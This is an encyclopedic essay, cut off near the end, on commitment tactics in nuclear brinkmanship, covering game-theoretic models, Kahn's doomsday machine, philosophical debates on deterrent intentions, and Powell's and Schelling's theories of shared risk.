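# Commitment Tactics in Nuclear Brinkmanship and Coercive Diplomacy

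## Why a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe

Commitment tactics are steps a government takes to make it damaging or impossible for itself to back out of a threat or promise. They play a large part in brinkmanship, in which a government deliberately raises a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, so that the other side gives way first. They also matter in coercive diplomacy, the use of threats and limited force to make an opponent stop or undo something. Since 1945 nuclear-armed states have tried or considered many such steps, including automatic retaliation, troops stationed in an attacker's path, alerts, deadlines, public pledges and pretending to be mad. Each is meant to make the government credible, so that its opponent thinks it is likely to do what it has threatened.

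*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the modern form of this problem to American policy after the Second World War. Washington wanted to contain Soviet power, but American voters would not pay for armies large enough to match the Soviet and Chinese ones, and no world body could enforce a promise to defend anyone. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Critics quickly saw that if the Soviet Union could strike back, a president would have to choose between abandoning the ally and starting a war that would destroy his own country. An opponent who expected him to abandon the ally had little reason to hold back.

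### The game of Chicken

The game of Chicken is a simple version of this problem from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers race toward each other, and each can keep going or swerve. A driver who swerves alone is humiliated, and if neither swerves, both die. *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lectures on national security strategy, describes a crisis between two states with the same structure. Each state either escalates or holds back, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to Player 1.

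| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 escalates** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

A player does better to hold back if it expects the other to escalate (−1 rather than −5), and to escalate if it expects the other to hold back (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes (equilibria) in which exactly one side gives way, and the payoffs don't determine which side that will be.

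In a third equilibrium, each player escalates some of the time. If the other side escalates with probability *p*, escalating yields an average of −5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 6*p*, and holding back yields −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one fifth. Both sides then escalate in 4 per cent of crises, only one escalates and wins in 32 per cent, and neither escalates in 64 per cent. Each player's average payoff is −0.2, slightly worse than if the crisis had never begun.

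### Reasoning backward from the last move

Now suppose that the players move in turn. Player 2 has announced, "If you escalate, so will I," and Player 1 must decide whether to believe it. If Player 1 escalates, Player 2 gets −5 for carrying out the threat and −1 for dropping it, so Player 2 drops it. Player 1 can work this out beforehand, and so escalates despite the announcement and gets 1. Reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction, and Slantchev (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, uses it as the test of whether a threat or promise is credible.

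A threat of nuclear war does not become credible just because the threatened act would hurt Player 1 badly. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat either before the event or after it. A bigger penalty does not by itself solve this problem. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat is too large only when its size makes the other side think it "too awful to be real", which fairly describes the problem with massive retaliation.

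The result reverses if Player 2 can visibly remove its own option to hold back before Player 1 moves. Player 1 then knows that escalating leads to −5 and holding back leads to −1, so it holds back and Player 2 gets 1. Having fewer options makes Player 2 better off only because it changes what Player 1 expects. Slantchev calls this burning bridges, after armies that destroyed the bridges behind them so that they could only go forward. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver, seeing this, has to yield. Schelling says the second driver has the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision, a term he borrowed from accident law.

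Schelling also gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The tactic fails in several ways, and Schelling listed most of them in the same essay.

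- The seller may go to the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet.
- Both sides may bind themselves at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each signing an irrevocable offer before the other's letter arrives. In Chicken the equivalent is two drivers who cannot stop.
- The other side may not believe in the constraint. Slantchev's example is a ruler used to absolute power, who may refuse to accept that Congress can really stop an American president from making a concession.

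Once a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo the commitment behind it, but they prefer different ways of doing so and may not manage it in time.

A driver who cannot stop is committed to going forward whatever the other driver does. A government that wants to prevent an attack must instead commit itself to firing if attacked and holding fire if not, because an unconditional commitment to nuclear war would mean starting one. The doomsday machine, an imagined device that would detect an attack and retaliate without human decision, is the extreme case. Any such mechanism is only as good as its ability to tell whether an attack has occurred.

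### Second strike, and the question about New York and Paris

Chicken treats the payoff of −5 as given, but in the nuclear case it depends on the weapons. A state has a second strike when it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, for instance with missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. When only one of two rivals has this ability, it may be able to threaten a war whose damage it could tolerate. When both have it, neither can save itself by striking first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. The weapons also became more powerful. Reiter notes that the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s were hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs used on Japan.

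Mutual destruction makes a threat less believable, but it also means that the threat need not be very believable to work. If an attacker gains 1 when the defender gives in, loses *L* when the defender retaliates, and gets 0 by staying put, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1/(1 + *L*). That threshold is one in six when *L* is 5 and one in a thousand when *L* is 999. Those who regard nuclear deterrence as stable rely on this kind of reasoning, which is strongest where a state threatens to answer an attack on its own territory. A government whose cities are already in ruins has little left to save by holding back, and few attackers would count on it to do so.

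Extended deterrence, a threat to fight on behalf of an ally, is much harder to believe. The defender's own cities are still intact when it must decide whether to fire, and firing would lead to their destruction. In the table, the defender loses 1 by giving in and 5 by retaliating, so an attacker may judge the chance of retaliation to be close enough to zero to take the risk, especially for a small prize. Popular accounts credit the French president Charles de Gaulle with the best-known version of this doubt, which asks whether an American president would really trade New York for Paris. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), from John F. Kennedy's visit to Paris that year, records de Gaulle telling Kennedy that he wants to discuss the NATO alliance "with utmost frankness". The doubt does not depend on de Gaulle's exact wording, because a government can be sincere about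 its alliance in peacetime and still prefer not to be destroyed for it when an attack comes.

Some Americans thought democracy made the doubt worse. According to Reiter, the diplomat George Kennan and others blamed pacifist and isolationist voters for the failure to stop Hitler and Mussolini in the 1930s, and feared that the same voters would later push presidents to desert their allies. Schelling suggested that a defence treaty between a strong and a weak state might best be understood as a way for the strong one to give up "an embarrassing freedom of choice".

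### Deterrence and compellence

The threats discussed so far are examples of deterrence, which means using a threat to stop someone from doing something. Compellence means using a threat to make someone do something or undo what they have done, for example by dismantling a weapons programme or withdrawing from captured land.

Slantchev argues that deterrent and compellent threats differ in timing and initiative. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, even for decades, and the side making it has to act only if the opponent attacks. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can get what it wants by delaying. He faults Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, for saying during the Cuban crisis of 1962 that he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over, since the Soviets needed only to wait until their missiles were operational.

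Most strategists think compellence is harder than deterrence, and backward reasoning suggests one cause. In deterrence, the opponent has the last clear chance to avoid disaster, because nothing happens unless the opponent crosses a line. In compellence, if the deadline passes and nothing has changed, the threatener has to choose between payoffs of −5 and −1. Deterrence also lets the opponent save face, since a state that has been deterred can claim that it never meant to attack. A state that withdraws its troops under an ultimatum gives way in public and may fear further demands. Slantchev concludes that threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. A threat costs money or lives when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds.

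Deterrence is vulnerable to salami tactics, in which the opponent advances in steps too small to justify the threatened response. Slantchev imagines the Soviets sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep things calm, then closing the road to West Berlin, none of which anyone would call an invasion. A threat of all-out nuclear war is especially vulnerable because the punishment is so much greater than the offence. Schelling's answer was to divide the threat into steps as well, as one might threaten a man who wants to kick a dog with a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. This works only if the punishment can be imposed in small amounts.

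### Tying hands, sinking costs and audience costs

Few governments can make retreat physically impossible, so more often they try to ensure that retreating would hurt them. The political scientist James Fearon gave this idea its standard form in two articles published in the 1990s.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political damage from making a public threat and not carrying it out, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. A president who vows on television to expel an invader but leaves the invader in place might lose votes at the next election. The model implies that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so democracies should be able to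 signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships.

The second article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), treats audience costs as one example of a wider tactic, tying hands. A government ties its hands when it makes backing down later worse for itself but loses nothing if nobody challenges it. The house buyer's bet is a small example. In the Chicken table, if a public pledge makes retreat worse by 3, Player 2 gets −4 for backing down and −5 for escalating, and still backs down. If the pledge makes retreat worse by 5, backing down is worth −6 and the threat becomes believable. The pledge has to lower the payoff for retreat by more than 4, the original gap between backing down and escalating. Nuclear threats strain the idea because it is hard to see how losing an election could matter as much to a leader as losing the country's cities.

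A government sinks costs when it spends money in advance without restricting its later choices. If Player 2 spends 2 on a show of force, backing down is now worth −3 and escalating −7. The difference is still 4, so Player 2's incentives don't change. Sinking costs can therefore work only as evidence, when the opponent does not know how much the state cares about the dispute and reasons that an indifferent state would not have spent the money. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek classifies the cost of building a nuclear base in an ally's country as a sunk cost and the later cost of running it as an instalment.

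Real signals of resolve rarely fall neatly into either sunk costs or tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army does both. It sinks costs because the state pays for it whatever happens, and it ties hands because it improves the odds of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples scholars commonly cite and found almost no clear-cut case of a sunk-cost signal. They argue that a state with money to spend on showing resolve would usually rather spend it on something that helps it win. In Quek's own experiments, low-cost signals of both kinds were no more convincing than free ones, and credibility rose only when the cost was high.

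In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also creates a greater risk of war. The table shows why. If Player 1 presses on anyway, a Player 2 who has made retreat worth −6 will fight, whereas an unbound Player 2 would have backed down.

Writers who agree on the problem disagree about what a government should do. Schelling's line of argument favours binding oneself, because an opponent who sees that a government cannot retreat must be the one to retreat. Reiter holds that governments keep a choice, and with good reason, because a binding commitment can drag them into the wrong war. Others, with July 1914 in mind, warn that rigid plans, once in motion, may carry leaders into a war that none of them had decided to start.

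## The case for removing the choice: the doomsday machine

If a government can still hold back after an attack, its opponent has reason to expect that it will. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) concluded that to make a threat as credible as possible, the threatener must leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out.

Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would welcome an excuse not to see it carried out. If the threatener has defined the forbidden act loosely, both can agree that it did not quite occur. An opponent who sees this loophole beforehand will take the threat less seriously. Schelling suggested that the American commitment to Taiwan in the 1950s had such a loophole, because it left unclear whether the United States would defend Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast. He advised attaching threats to visible acts and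 exact limits, even arbitrary ones, and never to intentions.

People also give up control in ordinary life to deter attackers. A truck carries a sign telling robbers that the driver cannot control the alarm and the lock. A bank fits a time lock to its vault so that threatening the manager won't open it. In Schelling's most drastic example, a person wears explosives that would obviously kill both him and anyone who assaulted him. He may be safer if he has no control over them, because an attacker could otherwise count on him choosing to live.

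A nuclear-armed government that took this reasoning to its conclusion would want a device that retaliated automatically and did so much damage that no attack could be worth it.

### Kahn's three machines

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, described a doomsday machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an abridged reprint in *Air Force Magazine*, contains the passage. Kahn used the device to examine the view, common at the time, that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. He did not want anyone to build it.

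Kahn asked his readers to suppose that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the country. The computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Apart from the possibility of coding errors, Kahn wrote, this Doomsday Machine would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack. The Soviet leader would know that ordering an attack would kill him and his whole population.

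Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extended the idea to aggression against allies and to minor provocations, where ordinary nuclear threats are hardest to believe. A computer would monitor world affairs, and Washington would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union listing every act that would lead the computer to blow up the world. The machine was supposed to let Americans stop thinking about defence, but Moscow would hurry to build its own, putting both countries in a game of Chicken in which neither could stop. Each government would race to publish its code first, and each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

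The device also has a weakness that Schelling identified in threats of all-out retaliation generally. When every offence brings the same total punishment, an enemy who has decided to commit a small one has a strong incentive to begin with an all-out strike instead.

If deterrence failed, Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine would automatically destroy both countries, each with the other's weapons. Kahn thought its main advantage over the Doomsday Machine was that political leaders would rather be killed by the enemy's equipment than by their own. He considered the idea especially dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Mutual assured destruction resembles it, except that leaders on both sides can still decide not to fire.

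### Why Kahn rejected the machine

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy, reproduces his list of the qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four. Its risk of accidents would depend on the sensors and the code, and nobody could control it, because it is designed to be uncontrollable.

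Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because it could not be controlled. He granted that it might make deterrence as likely to work as anything could, but a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also objected to replacing the computer with human operators, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He expected that most decision-makers, if forced to choose, would accept either near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack over the machine. He had once worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for the device, and was surprised to find that practically everyone rejected it.

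He also thought that building the machine might provoke an opponent more than anything short of an attack. Elsewhere in the book he warned against making an enemy so anxious that it preferred to get the war over with. A threat of general war over minor provocations would also trouble allies, who would find it too dangerous to live with if they believed it and could not rely on it for protection if they didn't.

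Kahn's case rests on how bad a failure would be, and he did not estimate how likely one was. He also relied on a judgement that the United States and the Soviet Union would refuse the machine, mainly because both had a great deal to lose and were fairly content with the status quo. He expected that other states would eventually become rich and technically competent enough to have advanced weapons and might still be desperate enough to gamble everything, so his argument is less reassuring about them.

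### A secret machine deters nobody

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the machine famous. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, writes in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn. Reiter notes that Kubrick also recruited Schelling as an adviser. The title character, a presidential adviser, says that an automatic and irrevocable device is "terrifying, and simple to understand, and completely credible and convincing".

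In the film the Soviet Union has already installed such a machine but has not yet told anyone. A rogue American commander sends his bombers to attack without the president's authority, one B-52 drops its bomb, and the machine goes off. Strangelove explains, too late, that the machine was pointless if kept secret.

Schelling had made the same point in general terms when he wrote that a threatener has to communicate both the threat and the commitment behind it. A secret machine does not change the chance of an attack but makes the consequences of any attack far worse.

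Announcing the machine deters opponents only if they believe the announcement. A government could claim to have a machine it had never built, and if everyone believed the claim, the bluff would deter as well as the real device with none of the danger. Opponents know this, so they would want evidence. The owner might show them the sensors and the code, but it is hard to prove that there is no hidden off-switch, and the owner would benefit from having one. Automation may still make a threat a little more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found some, though not consistent, evidence of this in *Out of the Loop*, which tested imaginary Russian threats on British politicians and members of the public. Reiter argues that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has ever tried to gain credibility by letting a computer start a war.

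The film also shows how much depends on the trigger threshold. Kahn's machine goes off after five explosions, Kubrick's after only one. With a low threshold, a single accident or disobedient officer could end the world, while a high one leaves room for salami tactics, since an attacker could set off four bombs without triggering Kahn's machine.

### Can a government intend what it would be wrong to do?

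Nobody would need a doomsday machine if leaders could decide in advance to retaliate and be certain they would do it. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers asked whether that was possible.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that a country would lose 100 in an attack, and that retaliating would bring its total loss to 1,000 because the enemy would fire everything it had left. The chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year if the enemy expects no retaliation and 0.05 per cent if it is sure of retaliation. A government that has firmly resolved to retaliate then loses 0.5 a year on average, while one that has resolved to hold back loses 1, so it is better to resolve to retaliate. But if an attack comes anyway, retaliating raises the country's loss from 100 to 1,000.

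Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined the moral side of this. He defined what he called a Special Deterrent Situation, in which four things are true:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely prevent it.
- The offence and the punishment would both do enormous harm, in roughly similar amounts, or the punishment would do less.
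- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

Bluffing does not solve the problem, because the definition assumes that the opponent would probably see through it. Kavka admitted that this assumption makes such situations rare, but he noted that writers on strategy, including Kahn, often held that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really means to retaliate.

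Kavka argued that in these situations it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle, which Aquinas, Kant and many others seem to have accepted, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is plausible because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what the opponent does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

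Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, and called such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To intend something rationally, one has to see adequate reasons for doing it, and this person sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. He can vow to retaliate, but then he is only trying to form the intention.

Kavka later invented the toxin puzzle, which raises the same problem without war or morality. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make him ill for a day. He would get the money before he was due to drink, so by then he would have no reason to go through with it. He knows this at midnight, so it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend to drink the toxin.

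In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier considered the rationality of deterrence rather than its morality, and concluded that carrying out a threat to retaliate could be rational. He argued that the policy should be judged as a whole. If resolving to retaliate gives the best expected result, then retaliating is part of a rational policy, even though it would be irrational considered by itself. He thought it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy but reject the actions it requires.

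The philosopher David Lewis disagreed. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he argued that one can consistently approve of a policy today and condemn the act it calls for tomorrow, because these are judgements about two different actions. In the example, forming the intention halves the expected loss, but carrying it out makes the loss ten times larger, whatever anyone decided beforehand. Lewis also thought it could be rational to commit oneself to acting irrationally.

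Gauthier and Lewis disagree about whether a past decision can give a reason to act once it can no longer achieve anything. Gauthier can better explain how a rational government could deter an opponent who can read its intentions, but his view is harder to defend after the attack, when it is hard to say what purpose retaliation would serve. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, partly sided with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, by contrast, argued that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

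According to Duncan MacIntosh, in Gauthier's 1984 theory it is rational to make and fulfil both promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate, but the version Gauthier published in 1994 keeps only the promises. The later test is whether a person who acts on an intention still does better than if he had never formed it. Someone who returns a favour as promised usually does, because he has already benefited from the other person's help, but someone who carries out a failed threat does not.

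Lewis and Gauthier agree that a government may gain by becoming one that will certainly retaliate. If Kavka is right, a government that stays rational and moral cannot become one just by resolving to retaliate. It could instead corrupt itself, find officers who would fire without hesitation, or build a machine that retaliates automatically. Lewis was troubled by the implication that, on these assumptions, the crews of missile silos and submarines protect their country by being ready to commit a massacre. He observed that automatic retaliation avoids the paradox, since nobody has to keep an intention that he would later have reason to drop. He considered the paradox irrelevant to actual American policy and mentioned other ways to deter, including leaving the opponent uncertain about what might happen.

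Kahn's machine falls outside Kavka's 1978 definition because killing everyone on Earth would do far more harm than the attack it was meant to punish. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka dropped the requirement that the two harms be similar and asked instead whether the probabilities and amounts of harm together strongly favour having the intention.

### How often could the machine misfire?

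The arithmetic for a machine has to include the chance that it goes off when nobody has attacked. Call the yearly risk of attack without the machine *a*, and the loss from an attack *L*. The machine cuts the yearly risk to *a′*, but it also has a yearly false-trigger rate *e*, and whenever it goes off the loss is *W*. Without the machine the expected yearly loss is *aL*. With it, the expected loss is (*a′* + *e*)*W*, because an attack and a false trigger lead to the same result. The machine is worth having only if

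(*a′* + *e*)*W* < *aL*, which means *e* < *aL*/*W* − *a′*.

With the earlier numbers, *a* is 1 per cent, *L* is 100, *a′* is 0.05 per cent and *W* is 1,000, so *aL* is 1. The table shows the expected loss with the machine at different false-trigger rates.

| False-trigger rate per year | Expected yearly loss with the machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.6 |
| 0.05% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 10.5 |

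The machine must therefore misfire less than once in 2,000 years, a chance below 0.05 per cent a year, even though it makes an attack twenty times less likely. Kahn's audiences seem to have been similarly wary of accidents. When he asked them to choose between a force that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and a force safe from accidents but open to a clever attack, most preferred the second.

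Nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching the machine run. Thirty years without a false trigger would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about 10 per cent a year, and showing that it was below 0.05 per cent would take about 6,000 such years. Engineers could estimate the rate from the reliability of the parts, but those estimates would leave out failures no one has thought of.

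The result depends heavily on *W*. If *W* is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the permitted false-trigger rate falls to zero. Above 2,000, even a perfect machine does more harm than good, because the remaining 0.05 per cent risk of attack carries a greater expected loss than the whole original risk. On these figures, anyone who counts the extinction of humanity as vastly worse than a nuclear attack on one country has to reject Kahn's device. If an attack would already destroy everything the country cares about, so that *L* equals *W*, the machine can misfire almost 1 per cent of the time and still be worth having. A secret machine fails the test whenever *W* is larger than *L*, because *a′* then equals *a*. With the numbers above, it would multiply the expected loss by at least ten.

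The calculation makes several assumptions, and most of them favour the machine:

- Someone can estimate the risk of attack with and without the machine, though no government has data on either.
- The false-trigger rate is the same in calm years and in crises. Real warning systems have produced false alarms, and a false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.
- The opponent does not build a machine too. If it does, both false-trigger rates count, and on the same figures the two together have to stay below the limit.
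- The machine costs nothing to build and provokes nobody.
- Average loss is the right measure, so that a tiny chance of total destruction is no worse than a larger chance of a proportionately smaller disaster.

It also does not settle whose losses count. Kahn thought perhaps two thirds of the world's people did not see the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union as theirs, and the machine would kill them too.

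Schelling had worked out a similar condition in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his version, the threatener gains 1 if the threat works and loses *Y* if it has to be carried out. A threat that is certain to be carried out is worth making only if the chance of its failing, or of its going off by accident, is below 1/(1 + *Y*). He compared the danger of accidents to that of a watchdog whose readiness to bite intruders makes it more likely to bite passers-by. Under his formulas, when certain retaliation is too dangerous, it is better to threaten a limited probability of disaster, just high enough that the opponent would rather give way.

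## The case for running a shared risk: threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's second answer to the credibility problem is for a leader to give up only part of his control. A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can take steps that make one a little more likely and threaten to take more. Schelling set this out in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

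Schelling imagined two mountaineers roped together near the edge of a cliff, each wanting the other to give in. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, because both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on the loose gravel, which makes a fall more likely but not certain. The climber who is more frightened, or who cares less about the quarrel, will give way. He pictured the brink as a slope that curves away gradually, so neither climber knows exactly where a foot will slip.

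The threat is believable because each step carries only a small expected loss. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 to a country and a step adds one chance in a thousand of war, the step's expected loss is about 1, which a government might well accept in a dispute worth 10 or 20. Schelling had advised dividing a large threat into small ones. A government cannot divide an all-out nuclear war this way, but it can raise the probability of one in small steps.

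A contest of risk also creates danger earlier than a doomsday machine does. Both sides are at risk from the first step until one of them gives way, whereas a machine that never misfired would endanger nobody as long as the opponent complied.

### How much risk is worth running

The political scientist Robert Powell built a series of mathematical models of such contests, beginning in the 1980s. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), he defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept to prevail.

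That limit is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the value of yielding and *d* the value of disaster. If a state has to run a total risk *r* of disaster in order to prevail, its average payoff from staying in is (1 − *r*)*w* + *rd*. If it yields at once it gets *s*. Staying in is better when

(1 − *r*)*w* + *rd* > *s*, which means *r* < (*w* − *s*)/(*w* − *d*).

The right-hand side is the critical risk. It equals what the state gains by winning instead of yielding, divided by what it loses if disaster comes instead of victory. Setting *w* = 1, *s* = 0 and *d* = −*L* gives the threshold of 1/(1 + *L*) for an attacker facing possible retaliation.

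Suppose Countries A and B are in a dispute over one of A's allies. A would lose the ally by yielding, while B would only miss out on a gain.

| | Prevailing (*w*) | Yielding (*s*) | Disaster (*d*) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | −10 | −1,000 | 20/1,010, about 2% |
| Country B | 10 | 0 | −1,000 | 10/1,010, about 1% |

Neither country will accept much risk, but A will accept twice as much as B. If both know this, B knows that A will stay in at any level of risk B would accept. B can then only choose between yielding now and yielding later, after a dangerous interval, so it yields now or never starts the quarrel. The weapons are equally destructive on both sides, yet A gets its way because it has more to lose by yielding. Powell points out that for this to happen, the countries need not know each other's exact limits, only which of them is more resolved.

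The critical risk also depends on how bad a disaster would be. A missile defence that halved the damage to B would change B's *d* to −500 and raise its critical risk from about 1 to about 2 per cent, almost the same as A's. Powell argues that an American missile defence would therefore make a weaker opponent somewhat more likely to back down. But unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably also raise the chance of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because Washington would press harder in crises. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation applies similar reasoning to arsenal size and concludes that a state with more nuclear weapons than its rival will run greater risks.

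In Powell's account, leaders at every point dislike both raising the risk and backing down, and they stay in a crisis only while backing down seems worse. Powell thinks some historians have missed this and counted leaders' obvious reluctance to take risks as evidence against the theory. Because the theory already predicts that reluctance, a critic such as Reiter, who denies that states practise brinkmanship at all, needs to show that leaders avoided raising the risk.

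### Why both sides stay in too long

With full knowledge there would be no crises in Powell's account. They happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolved one.

Suppose B wrongly suspects that A hardly cares about its ally. If yielding were worth 5 to A, A's critical risk would be only 5/1,010, or about 0.5 per cent, so B can test its suspicion by staying in until the risk passes that level. The 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lowers B's expected payoff by about 5, and B wins 10 if its suspicion is right. The test is therefore worthwhile if B thinks the odds are slightly better than even that A hardly cares. In fact A is determined, so B eventually yields and gets the 0 it could have had at the start, after both countries have run a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. That risk reduces the average value of A's victory from 10 to about 5.

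A country can also run far more risk in total than it would have accepted at the outset, because the risks it has already survived don't affect its next decision. Suppose each extra day of the crisis carries a one in a thousand chance of disaster. For B, one more day is worthwhile if the chance that A will give way that day is slightly above 10 per cent. For A, which has more to lose by yielding, a chance of about 5 per cent that B will give way is enough. If B stays that hopeful for 50 days, it will have run a total risk of nearly 5 per cent, about five times its original limit. A careful government would become less hopeful each time A refused to give way, and would back down sooner.

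These calculations leave out conventional military strength, as most early models of brinkmanship did. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added the trade-off that using more force can put more pressure on an opponent but also make nuclear war more likely. In that model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which considers the same trade-off, argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if, among other things, it has a conventional attack that can succeed without pushing the fighting past a level the state has chosen. A state with such an option has less need to frighten its rival with the risk of losing control.

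### Someone still has to choose

The models assume that a crisis can slide into nuclear war by itself. Pauly and McDermott dispute this in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Warships may collide or a pilot may stray across a border, but unless someone has built a doomsday machine, a leader then has to decide what to do. Even an accidental nuclear explosion does not start a nuclear war unless someone chooses to respond with another nuclear weapon.

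After the collision, A's leader can still yield and get −10 or go to war and get −1,000. B's leader has a similar choice between 0 and −1,000. If both are rational, neither chooses war after the accident, just as neither would have chosen it before. Both can work this out in advance, so the accident carries no risk of war and frightens nobody, which badly damages the theory. Powell made a related point in a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott quote. If leaders remain in control, he argued, Schelling's threat depends on somebody acting irrationally, and if that is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

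Pauly and McDermott therefore describe the cliff as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured but still able to decide whether to climb back up. Pauly and McDermott ask why anyone would jump from there.

Schelling wrote that the uncertainty must come from outside the threatener's control, and Pauly and McDermott find much of it in the leader's own mind. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning. People who have been attacked often want revenge even when it will not help them. Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an opponent's government as more united than it is, so they may mistake a local commander's blunder for an order from the top. An opponent who knows this cannot be sure that rational calculation will decide the outcome, and that doubt gives the threat its force. Pauly and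 McDermott give the example of Secretary of State James Baker, who told the Iraqi foreign minister in 1991 that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on American troops, the American people "would demand vengeance".

This explains how war could remain possible while leaders kept their power to choose, but it makes the size of the risk very hard to judge. Pauly and McDermott offer illustrations, some from centuries before nuclear weapons, and do not test or model how two frightened governments would affect each other. Much of their psychological evidence concerns people in general, although they argue that the process of reaching high office favours traits such as narcissism that make matters worse. Emotion can also make war less likely, because they say fear makes people more cautious, and a leader on the brink of war may well be more afraid than angry.

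The critical-risk formula still works if the danger comes from psychology, because it needs only some value for *r*. But if Pauly and McDermott are right, leaders are bad at estimating that value and usually guess too low. A leader who will accept a risk of up to 2 per cent, but who estimates the risk at a quarter of its actual level, will stay in the crisis until the actual risk reaches 8 per cent.

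### Three places the chance could come from

Defenders of Schelling's theory can look for a danger that does not depend on a leader losing his temper, perhaps in accidents, people acting without authority, or limited nuclear strikes.

Accidents are the most familiar source of shared risk. Schelling compared a continuing crisis to repeated rounds of Russian roulette, and he thought a fighter pilot buzzing another aircraft was the purest real example of a threat that leaves something to chance. Leaders can raise the odds of an accident by moving forces closer together or putting them on alert, and there is historical evidence as well as theory on how real alerts affect opponents. For collisions and stray aircraft, there is a strong objection that a leader who knows what happened has no reason to answer with nuclear war.

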